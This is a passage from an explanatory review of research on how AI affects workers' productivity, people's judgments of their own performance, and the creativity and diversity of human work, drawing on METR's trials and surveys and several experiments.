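The example assumes she can tell which tasks suit AI. The first trial supports this, since developers were able to predict which tasks AI would work relatively well on, even though their forecasts were too optimistic overall.

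Selection bias made Anthropic's interviews look too favourable, because people who had given up on Claude weren't interviewed. It had the opposite effect in METR's trial, because the developers who depended most on AI stayed away. METR (2026) concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit and that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

That is likely, but other problems make the size of the benefit hard to judge. Some developers said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI, so the times with and without it may not be for equivalent results. Some had trouble recording their time because they did something else while an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps by itself) was working. Some were less likely to finish a task when the coin toss meant they couldn't use AI, and one finished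 none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the tasks that would have taken longest by hand, working without AI would look quicker than it was.

METR lists six other ways to study the question:

- **Shorter, more intensive experiments**, perhaps with higher pay, so that more people keep to the rules.
- **Records of ordinary work**, such as transcripts of what developers ask AI agents to do. These are plentiful, but people choose when to use AI.
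- **Questionnaires**, with more careful wording.
- **Fixed tasks** that the researchers choose, so that developers can't hold any back. The tasks may then be less like real work.
- **Tests of AI agents working alone**, which show what the tools can do but not how much they help a person.
- **Assigning people instead of tasks**, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would need to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need many more participants to be equally precise.

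A METR researcher collected 5,305 transcripts from seven colleagues who used the agent Claude Code in January 2026, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. METR reports time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person, and regards these as rough upper limits on the real productivity gain. Several of the staff also estimated their own savings, and all of their estimates were lower than the figures from the transcripts, partly because the model tended to overestimate how long people would take without AI.

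### Three times as fast, but how much more valuable?

One reason to treat those savings as upper limits is that people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise do. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, which AI doesn't speed up. In the other four, she uses AI to build a website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 156 hours, so she can truthfully say that she is 156 / 40 = 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent three weeks on that website. If it is worth only as much to her employer as six hours of her usual work, the value of her week's output has risen from 40 hours of usual work to 42, or by 5%.

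In a note on this distinction, METR (2026) shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between two measures of speed:

$$\text{speed-up on old tasks} \;\le\; \text{gain in value} \;\le\; \text{speed-up on new tasks}$$

Old tasks are the ones she would have done without AI, and new tasks are the ones she does with it. In the example, the three figures are 1, 1.05 and 3.9. A trial that asks developers to list their tasks in advance will tend to measure something closer to the left-hand side, while a user looking back over a busy week will probably report something closer to the right-hand side.

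Faster work on one part of a job may also add little to the whole. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the amount of finished software didn't rise to match. With AI agents, the main obstacle was code review. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent more of the code back for changes.

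METR therefore asked about both speed and value when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included software engineers, researchers, academics, students and founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates for value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. If METR had asked only about speed, AI would have appeared much more helpful.

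METR asked about value in three ways to check the answers against one another. For example, it asked how long people would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of that value they would have produced in a month without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the second. Answers to the two questions were moderately correlated but noticeably different overall. METR removed only ten people for answers that were badly inconsistent or impossible.

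Consistency of this kind is weak evidence of accuracy, as METR acknowledges. The developers in the first trial were also consistent, forecasting a 24% time saving and later estimating 20%, but they were wrong both times. Survey respondents also said that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 by March 2025, around the time METR was measuring a slowdown. They may have been right, since they were different people from the trial's developers and did different work. But they were recalling their situation a year earlier, and people tend to revise such memories to fit what they now believe.

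Other evidence also suggests that the answers were too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been the most likely to do so. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could find public examples of the work for only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the first trial, so they may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate, and METR leans slightly towards this explanation. METR also says that they may have corrected too much, or that AI may be less useful for their work. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by informing a random half of respondents about the first trial before they answer, and measuring how much time AI actually saves all of them.

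METR still argues that surveys are worth running. They are cheap and can reach far more kinds of worker than trials. AI companies can easily run them on their own staff, and people can describe benefits that nobody thought to measure. Trials are becoming more expensive as people give up more by working without AI, and they also miss things, as the withheld tasks showed. METR recommends asking about value rather than speed. It also suggests giving priority to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge more impartially than the people doing the work. That seems sensible, although managers can't see how the work would have gone without AI either.

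More recently, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Instead of relying on a trial, it used staff surveys, about 15 interviews and internal data on models, computing power and staffing, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity, but it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on the method of analysis. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

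## Logic problems solved with ChatGPT

METR compared how fast developers thought they were with how fast they actually were. Researchers can make the same comparison for reasoning if they use problems with right answers. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues used 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, which American law schools use to select students. In one problem, a writer argues that a lie detector is worthless if someone who knows they are lying can fool it, and participants choose which of five statements the argument implies.

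The researchers recruited American adults online and showed them each problem beside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o. Participants had to send at least one message per problem and could copy the whole question with a button. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer, and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had got right.

In the first experiment, everyone used ChatGPT. The researchers compared their scores with those of 3,543 people in an earlier study, who had averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI. In the second experiment, they also recruited a new group to work without AI, and promised everyone a 50 pence bonus for an accurate estimate.

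| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People scored about 3.5 points higher with ChatGPT. They overestimated their scores by about as much, but so did people without AI. In the second experiment, ChatGPT raised the average score by 3.6 points and the average estimate by 3.5, so on average people accounted for its help almost exactly.

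Others have usually described the research differently. Aalto University titled its news release about it *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) also concludes that AI widens the gap between people's actual and perceived performance. The first experiment gives some support for this, because its participants overestimated themselves about twice as much as the earlier sample, according to the researchers' statistical model. In the second experiment, the same model showed no clear difference between people with and without AI.

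The second comparison is fairer because both groups came from the same website at about the same time and could earn the same bonus. It is still imperfect because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI, mostly for finishing too quickly, but only 5 of the 250 with AI.

### Bias and sensitivity

There are two ways to be wrong about one's own answers. Suppose Ana and Ben each solve five problems, get the first three right and the last two wrong, and estimate that they got four right. These are their confidence ratings:

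| Problem | Answer | Ana's confidence | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | Right | 80 | 70 |
| 3 | Right | 70 | 50 |
| 4 | Wrong | 60 | 80 |
| 5 | Wrong | 50 | 60 |

Bias is the estimated score minus the actual score, so Ana and Ben both have a bias of 4 − 3 = +1. Their average confidence is also the same, at 70. But Ana was more confident in every one of her right answers than in either of her wrong ones, and Ben wasn't.

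This second kind of self-knowledge is called sensitivity. To measure it, researchers pair each right answer with each wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the person was more confident in the right answer, counting ties as half. Researchers call this share the area under the curve, or AUC. Ana and Ben each have 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. Ana was more confident in the right answer in all six, for a sensitivity of 1. Ben was in only three, for a sensitivity of 0.5, which is what someone would get on average by choosing confidence ratings at random. If they could each recheck two answers, Ana would pick the two she got wrong, while Ben would pick problems 3 and 5 and find only one of his mistakes.

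People in the second experiment were poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and ChatGPT made little difference. Average sensitivity, a measure of this ability, was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it. ChatGPT made people more confident overall. Average confidence in wrong answers was 83 among those using it, compared with 73 among people working alone.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own knowledge of AI. In both experiments, people who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, though they scored no better. One of the researchers, Robin Welsch, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The correlation was only about .2, so of two people picked at random, the one claiming more technical knowledge would have the larger overestimate about 56 times in 100. People who overrate their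 scores may also overrate their expertise, which would produce the correlation even if knowing about AI had no effect on confidence.

Another widely reported finding is that ChatGPT removed the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of low scorers to overestimate themselves more than high scorers do, but the effect disappeared only in the researchers' statistical model. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by an average of 4.5 points and the highest-scoring by 1.7. These averages don't support the statement in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) that both groups inflated their scores by similar amounts with ChatGPT. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because someone who scores 16 out of 20 can't overestimate by more than 4. The model tries to allow for limits like this and for luck.

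### Who solved the problem?

The researchers ran ChatGPT alone on the problems 100 times. It averaged 13.65, slightly more than people scored with its help. About three quarters of participants' messages copied all or part of a question. In the first experiment, 59% of participants said they relied heavily on ChatGPT, some of them "blindly". Much of the score people got with ChatGPT therefore came from ChatGPT itself, and on average they did not improve on what it scored alone.

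Participants in the first experiment guessed that they would have scored 11.6 without AI. Nobody tested them without it, but the earlier sample had scored 9.5, so they probably overrated their unaided ability by about 2 points. They also credited ChatGPT with a gain of 4.9 points (16.5 − 11.6), when the measured gain was about 3.5. People in the second experiment who worked without AI thought they had scored 13.6. People may give lower estimates when they imagine working without AI than when they actually do, as they did in the sham-AI puzzle experiment by Kosch and colleagues. The bonus and the different samples could also explain some of the difference between 11.6 and 13.6.

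People could also mistake the chatbot's contribution for their own. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. Those who searched online failed to distinguish accurately between what they knew and what they had looked up. In a summary of the work quoted on MindBlog (2021), Ward adds that using Google made people too optimistic about how much they would know without the internet. A chatbot could make the distinction even harder than a search engine does, because a search engine returns pages that other people visibly wrote. A chatbot answers the user's own question, often building on her half-formed idea, and she may then reword the result.

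Fluent answers may make this worse. When people work through a logic problem alone, getting stuck is a warning that they may be wrong. A chatbot's explanation removes that warning even if the answer is wrong. Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct. In another experiment, by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after they stopped using it.

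Using a chatbot's advice can also raise people's confidence in themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. In one experiment, they randomly chose which of 300 participants saw advice from an AI, and those who saw it became more confident both in the AI and in themselves. This self-confidence may be justified, since the question was "How confident were you in planning this event?" and people with good advice have reason to feel confident.

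An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests what she might miss. They secretly deleted an important step from the advice, then let 200 people choose whether to see it. Plans by people who looked at the advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for people who declined it. But only 15% of the plans made with advice included the deleted step, compared with 30% of those made without. The two groups may have differed in other ways because people chose for themselves, but the pattern is what one would expect if many people assumed a long, polished answer was complete.

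Two other experiments found different effects on people's confidence. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three designs meant to make people think harder, including one that gave guided hints. Of the 85 participants, those who used the ordinary chatbot learned the least but still felt that they understood the material well. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), by contrast, people writing with a chatbot came to trust it more and their own abilities less. This may be because writers can see that the chatbot's sentences are better than theirs, while people who have just read a clear explanation have nothing to compare their understanding with.

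### Predicting a test without AI

People in the law-school experiments overestimated the scores they got with ChatGPT. This isn't evidence that people confuse its reasoning with their own, because they don't need to separate the two to estimate a combined score. A better test is to let people practise with a chatbot, then ask how well they will do without it.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in August 2026 with 704 people in the United Kingdom. Participants practised on ten fraction problems and saw the correct solution after each. They then predicted how many of six similar problems they would solve without AI, and took the test. They were randomly assigned to one of five groups. One had no AI, and the other four had an assistant that gave hints by default and full answers on request. Some of these four groups also received comments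 on how they were using the assistant, earned fewer points the more help they requested, or both.

| Condition | Predicted score out of 6 | Actual score out of 6 | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.93 |
| AI | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0.53 |
| AI with comments | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| AI with points for effort | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.68 |
| AI with both | 3.3 | 3.8 | 0.55 |

All five groups underestimated their own performance, and the differences in accuracy between them were small enough to be due to chance. Sensitivity was between 0.70 and 0.76 in every group, also with no reliable differences.

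People with the plain assistant got 77% of the practice problems right. They predicted they would score 53% on the test and scored 62%. They didn't mistake their assisted score for their own ability, and if anything they gave the assistant too much credit for their practice score.

There is weak evidence of an effect in the other direction. Combined, the four groups with AI underestimated themselves by about a third of a problem less than the group without it. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100, but such gaps are easy to find when the comparison is chosen after seeing the results. A new experiment would have to confirm the effect.

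People overestimated themselves on the logic problems and underestimated themselves on fractions. AI can't be the main reason for this difference, because the groups without AI differed in the same way. Both of those groups were judging their own work, so the main reason also can't be that one experiment asked about assisted scores and the other about unaided ones.

Feedback is a likelier explanation. Maier's participants saw the right answer after every practice problem, so they knew how often they had been wrong, whereas Fernandes and colleagues describe no such feedback. The subject may matter too, since many adults think they are bad at fractions, while a wrong answer on a law-school test can look sensible. People may also be more cautious about a test they are about to take than about one they have finished. The bonus probably mattered little, since overestimates were about as large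 with it as without it, though 50 pence may have been too little to make anyone think harder.

The way the question is asked could still affect the estimates of people who use AI. Fernandes and colleagues asked people with ChatGPT how many problems they thought they had solved "using the AI", which could have led them to count its answers as their own. Maier's participants knew before practising that they would take the test without AI, so they may have kept track of what they could do themselves.

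They also used the assistant sparingly. Nearly a third of the people with the plain version never used it, and only 39% asked for a full answer. People who hand over more of the work may be worse at predicting how they will do alone. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which high-school students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot didn't recognise that they had learned less.

### "I reason better with AI"

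A participant in the law-school experiments who said this would probably have been right about her score. She would have had less reason to think her own reasoning had improved, since she could have scored just as well by copying ChatGPT's answers. The accuracy of her estimate of the joint score also depended on the model. If she had used a newer chatbot that got 19 of the 20 problems right and accepted all its answers, an estimate of 17 would have been too low, even if she understood her own reasoning just as well.

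A user can separate her own reasoning from the chatbot's by writing down her answer before she opens the chat. Suppose she does this for 20 problems and gets 10 right alone, the chatbot gets 14 right, and 14 of her final answers are right. The chatbot has raised her score by 4, but she has done no better than it would have by itself. If 17 of her final answers are right, she must be rejecting some of the chatbot's mistakes, which takes reasoning of her own. Neither result shows whether she would now get more than 10 right on a new set of problems without the chatbot.

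## Stories and ideas written with AI, and after it was removed

Unlike the law-school problems, a story has no right answer to mark it against, so researchers have to ask readers what they think of it. They also have to compare it with other people's stories, because an idea that fifty people have at once isn't very original. Doshi and Hauser (2024) did both in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*.

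### Better stories that were more alike

Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in the United Kingdom, who weren't chosen for their writing skill, to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. The researchers randomly assigned each writer a setting (at sea, in a jungle or on another planet) and a level of AI help. One group had no AI, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Writers couldn't paste these ideas into their stories. Nearly nine in ten of those who could ask for an idea did so.

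Another 600 people then read six stories each, without knowing that some of the writers had had help, and rated them on nine-point scales. The novelty score combined ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score covered how well it suited its audience and whether it could become a publishable book. These are the differences from the group without AI:

| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
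|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the rest of the group's stories (100-point scale) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The AI-assisted stories scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher for novelty and usefulness on the nine-point scale. Readers also enjoyed them more and found more plot twists in them, but didn't find them funnier.

Before writing, everyone had taken the Divergent Association Task, in which people name ten unrelated nouns. Low scorers gained the most from the AI. When these writers had up to five AI ideas, readers rated their stories about 11% higher for both novelty and usefulness, and as much as 27% higher for how well written they were. This brought them level with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing from the AI.

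Similarity rose by less than one point in 100, but that is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range covered by the stories people wrote without AI. The stories probably became more similar because writers built on the ideas they saw. GPT-4 received the same request every time someone asked for an idea about the sea, and its answers had a lot in common.

### Ten writers and three plots

An invented example shows how every story can improve while the stories become less varied as a group. Ten people each write a story about the sea. Without AI, two write about a mutiny and the other eight each choose a different plot. With AI, the chatbot suggests a treasure map to five people, a ghost ship to three and a sea monster to two. All ten use the suggestion, and readers rate every story one point higher than the one its writer would have written alone.

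| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Different plots | 9 | 3 |
| Pairs of stories with the same plot | 1 of 45 | 14 of 45 |

One of the writers produces a lively story about a treasure map instead of the dull one about a seasick cook that she would otherwise have written. She is right that her story is better, and the idea is new to her. But she can't tell from her story or her chat that four other people were given the same map. Remembering more accurately or being more honest wouldn't help her, because the evidence is in the other people's stories. The same is true for the copywriter.

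The readers in the experiment could hardly have noticed the similarity either. Each read only two stories with the same setting, so they rarely had the chance to see a plot repeated. This helps explain why readers found the AI-assisted stories more novel even though the stories were more alike. An editor who read all ten sea stories might give the fifth one with a treasure map a much lower rating.

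Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person does better by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off. If the writer with the seasick cook stops using her chatbot, the set of stories gains one more plot, but her own score drops by a point. She has little reason to stop unless somebody rewards variety.

### How much narrower the ideas become

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI produced more creative work than people who worked alone (*g* = 0.27), but their ideas were less diverse (*g* = −0.86). AI working alone was about as creative as people working alone.

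The 0.27 figure comes from 12 of the studies, with 2,798 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.53. Results varied a great deal between studies, and Holzner and colleagues' estimate of this variation implies that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.57 across settings. If the effects follow a bell curve, AI makes people's work less creative in nearly a third of settings, even though it helps on average. Members of the public gained the most (0.65), while academics and business people showed no clear gain. That fits Doshi and Hauser's finding that weaker writers benefited most.

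The figure for diversity is less certain because it comes from only four studies with 1,017 participants. One of them evaluated short stories by people and by 60 language models. In their analysis of creative quality, Holzner and colleagues list this study only as a comparison between people and AI, not between people working with and without AI, so it may not belong in the diversity average. Removing the most extreme result changes that average from −0.86 to −0.66.

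de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, had more to work with: 19 studies and 61 comparisons. They too found that AI makes people's work more alike, but the effect was much smaller. The conference version of their analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives it as *d* = 0.33. On a bell curve, this means that about 63% of AI-assisted pieces are closer to the crowd than the average unaided piece. Holzner's figure would make it about 81%. The smaller estimate is probably nearer the truth, since it draws on almost five times as many studies.

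The narrowing was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as suggesting improvements to public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paper clip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). Dolan also reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer found a small loss of diversity outside the laboratory, in studies that compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Such comparisons can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same years.

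In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues examined personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. They hypothesize that AI makes the wording of texts more varied but the ideas more alike. If so, an applicant who uses a chatbot could easily overestimate how original her statement is, because she can see that her vocabulary has become richer but not how many other applicants have told the same story about learning from failure.

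Choosing a less popular chatbot may not help her much. Dolan describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. The chatbots' answers were more alike than the people's, probably because companies train their models on much of the same text.

How much a loss of variety matters depends on what the ideas are for. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared students' ideas with GPT-4's for new products that college students could buy for under $50. Potential customers were more willing to buy the AI's products, and its ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%, but they were less varied. A company that needs one good product may accept that, but there is more to lose for a publisher who needs forty different novels, or a society that hopes somebody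 will think of something unexpected.

Other creative work shows a similar pattern. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an article by Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes later experiments, including caption contests and collaborative storytelling, in which AI again improved individual work but made the whole set less diverse. In programming, *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) found that people wrote better code with AI, with about as many unique ideas as in code they wrote alone, but their solutions to algorithmic problems were more alike. They also spent less time generating ideas with AI and didn't use the time it saved them to think more creatively.

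### Rewarding originality

The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment had no particular reason to stand out, unlike the copywriter, whose client won't pay for a slogan that sounds like everyone else's. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested whether a reward for standing out makes a difference. In one randomised trial, 200 people wrote short stories. In another, 400 people wrote pitches of about a hundred words for a digital camera. Half of the people in each trial could use a chatbot running GPT-5 mini however they liked.

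Jo and Raghavan also varied how participants could earn a bonus. They told half of the participants to stand out from thousands of competitors and paid bonuses only for the most original work. The others earned a bonus if their writing met a quality standard.

Most people with the chatbot asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar to one another, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". But people rarely submitted a draft unchanged, and their edits restored much of the missing variety. In the camera trial, chatbot users competing for an originality bonus wrote more varied pitches than those working for a quality bonus. The smaller story trial found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. Originality bonuses did not make AI-assisted writing as varied as writing done without AI in either trial.

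The people rewarded for originality kept using the chatbot but copied less of its text, and their writing was slightly worse. Unlike the others, they were competing for a limited number of prizes, so rivalry may explain some of the effect. Jo and Raghavan also found that people with more experience of AI relied more heavily on its suggestions and wrote texts that were more alike.

Another remedy is to change what the chatbot suggests. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the core of Doshi and Hauser's experiment but gave writers a more varied set of AI plots, and concluded that this can make the stories less similar. In the invented example, a chatbot that gave ten different plots to ten writers could improve every story and leave the set as varied as before. Terwiesch and colleagues made AI product ideas almost as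 varied as people's by several methods, such as giving the model randomly chosen personas or pooling ideas from different companies' models. They also found that newer models produce more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. The narrowing therefore comes partly from how people currently use chatbots, and it may shrink.

### After five days with ChatGPT

Everything so far concerns work that people did with AI available. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, also tested what people could do once it was removed. They randomly assigned 61 university students to a ChatGPT group or a control group. Each day for a week, the students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, and they also proposed new features for a product, such as virtual-reality glasses. The ChatGPT group used GPT-4 from the second day to the sixth. Everyone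 worked without AI on the first and seventh days, and again a month later, when they listed uses for a sponge.

Raters who didn't know which group a student was in scored each use for novelty, and the researchers added up each student's scores. They also measured how similar the students' answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the results for the everyday objects:

| | ChatGPT group's novelty | Control group's novelty | ChatGPT group's similarity | Control group's similarity |
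|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, nobody had ChatGPT | 8.8 | 7.5 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Day 6, one group had ChatGPT | 39.8 | 14.8 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Day 7, nobody had ChatGPT | 17.6 | 13.0 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Day 30, nobody had ChatGPT | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Scores can be compared only within the same day, because the object changed between days. On day 6, the students with ChatGPT scored well over twice as high as the control group. Some of that gap came from having more ideas, since the score is a sum. On day 7, when they worked without ChatGPT, most of the advantage was gone.

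Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gives people a temporary lift but "boxes human creative capability in the long run". The students' scores don't support the claim about the long run. After losing ChatGPT, the students who had used it did about as well as the control group, and any differences usually favoured them. On day 7 they scored higher for novelty, though this narrowly missed statistical significance, and their product proposals were rated significantly more useful. The paper gives two inconsistent results for novelty on day 30, neither of which suggests harm. One table shows almost no difference, as above, and another shows a significant advantage for the former ChatGPT users.

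The experiment had about 30 students in each group, though, so it could have missed a moderate loss. On day 7 the two groups' usefulness scores for the everyday objects were almost equal, but the margin of error was about half a standard deviation either way.

The lasting similarity is the more worrying result. On days when one group had ChatGPT, its answers were more alike than the control group's by 0.09 to 0.16. The gap fell to 0.03 on day 7 but was 0.06 on day 30. An after-effect of using ChatGPT should fade, but the gap was larger after a month than after a day. Perhaps the sponge happened to suit one group's habits of thought. The day 30 test was also part of a follow-up survey rather than the laboratory week, and if students completed it unsupervised, a few may have asked ChatGPT.

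A statistical test of similarity will also make the results look far more certain than they are if it treats pairs of people as independent. A group of 31 people contains 465 pairs, and one person's unusual answers affect 30 of them. A study with many more people and several objects would show whether the effect is real.

### Answers, guidance or no help

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025) ran two larger experiments in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, testing answers from AI separately from advice. In the first, 460 people listed creative uses for three everyday objects, spending two minutes on each. A third saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o, a third saw seven general strategies for thinking of uses, and the rest had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute to clear their minds, and listed uses for a new object without help. A language model trained on human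 ratings scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5.

While help was available, no group was clearly more original than the others. GPT-4o's suggestions scored about half a point higher than the ideas people submitted after seeing them, so people either didn't recognise good suggestions or preferred to think of their own. In the unaided round, people who had seen strategies were less original than people who had never had help, and each person's ideas were more similar to one another. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not clearly differ from those who had never had help.

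In the second experiment, 640 people had a minute for each of five word puzzles from the Remote Associates Test, which asks for a word that goes with three others. For the first three puzzles, one group saw GPT-4o's answer, another saw words GPT-4o associated with each clue and some encouragement to look for connections, and a third had no help. People who saw the answers solved more of these puzzles than the other groups. On two further puzzles without AI, the group that had seen associated words scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the group that had worked alone (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). The group that had seen answers again showed no clear difference from the group that had worked alone.

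Kumar and colleagues write that AI help "may inadvertently hinder independent creative performance", but their experiments show this clearly only for guidance, not for direct answers. This is surprising, because guidance sounds better for learning, as the data quality manager in Anthropic's interviews also thought. But a good tutor responds to what the student has tried, and this guidance was a fixed block of text that people had to read while the clock was running. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it may have overloaded or tired them, or interrupted the sudden insight that solves such puzzles. The experiments show that one kind of coaching can backfire, but not whether a better kind would.

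### What participants said about their creativity

Several of these researchers also asked people about themselves. In Doshi and Hauser's study, writers who had been offered AI ideas rated their own stories no higher than the other writers did, although readers preferred the AI-assisted stories. The writers' self-ratings seem to have missed a real benefit. Each writer produced only one story, so they had nothing to compare it with.

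The comparison is also weaker than it looks because the 293 writers rated only one story each, while readers supplied 3,519 evaluations. If the writers' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of writers would be about half a point, more than the gain the readers reported. The writers could have noticed an improvement too small for the experiment to detect.

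Kumar and colleagues asked people to complete the sentence "I am more creative than X% of humans" before and after each experiment. The average answer at the start was 48% in the first experiment and 46% in the second. In the first experiment, ratings fell whether or not people had had help. In the second, they fell more in both AI groups than in the group without AI, and more than twice as much in the guidance group.

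Some of these impressions matched the results. People who had received guidance on the word puzzles found the unaided ones hardest and did worst on them. But in the first experiment, people who had seen AI ideas found it easier than the others to think of uses for the last object, though their uses were no more original.

In *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 36 students from a range of engineering and other subjects sketched a laboratory building and then revised the sketch. For the revision, half generated images with DALL-E 3, an AI image generator, and half looked at photographs of real buildings on the website ArchDaily. After each stage, the students rated statements such as "I have a good imagination" from 1 to 5. These statements measure what psychologists call creative self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their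 own creative ability.

| Confidence in own creativity | Before revising | After revising |
|---|---|---|
| AI images | 3.80 | 3.57 |
| Photographs of buildings | 3.54 | 3.74 |

Confidence in general creativity fell in the AI group and rose in the other, and the difference between these changes was barely statistically significant. But the AI group happened to start out more confident, so some of its fall may be unusually high first ratings returning to normal. The gap between the two groups' final ratings was small enough to be chance. Confidence about the particular sketch didn't differ reliably between the groups.

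The students' designs did not differ reliably overall either. Among the half whose first sketches had received lower marks, those who used AI produced better revisions than those who used photographs. That agrees with Doshi and Hauser's result for weaker writers, but the evidence is thin. The eight judges agreed so little that some students may have been placed in the lower half only because particular judges disliked their sketches. The judges were also marking clarity, detail and visual communication, and a design can do well on all three without being original.

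*When AI Sparks Less* (Endres, Schöttl and Baisch, 2026) reports an experiment with 82 people in which using AI lowered their motivation and their ratings of their own creative skills. Their ratings of their performance didn't change. The lower skill ratings are evidence of lower confidence, but people may have been just as skilled as before.

These results seem to contradict the surveys in which about 60% of Chinese students said that AI had improved their creativity. But those students had chosen to use AI, while most people in these experiments were randomly assigned to use it. The questions also differed. Someone can believe that ChatGPT helps her be creative and still think less of her own imagination after watching it produce seven good ideas in a few seconds. A researcher who asked her only about help would report a benefit and miss the harm to her confidence.

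### The case for lasting harm

Some writers already treat lasting damage to creativity as likely. In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) argue that people pay too much attention to what AI adds and too little to the abilities it may weaken, and they compare AI with satellite navigation. They call this a hypothesis, and much of their paper is about how to test it.

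The experiments above provide little support for it so far. Kumar's participants used AI for six minutes in one experiment and three in the other, and took the unaided test shortly afterwards, so a poor result may be only temporary. Liu's students used ChatGPT for five days, which is closer to normal use, and showed no loss of novelty or usefulness. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that ideas remain more alike after people stop using AI, but they call the evidence preliminary, and only a few studies had tested this. They told Dolan that their findings "do not show that using AI reduces creativity".

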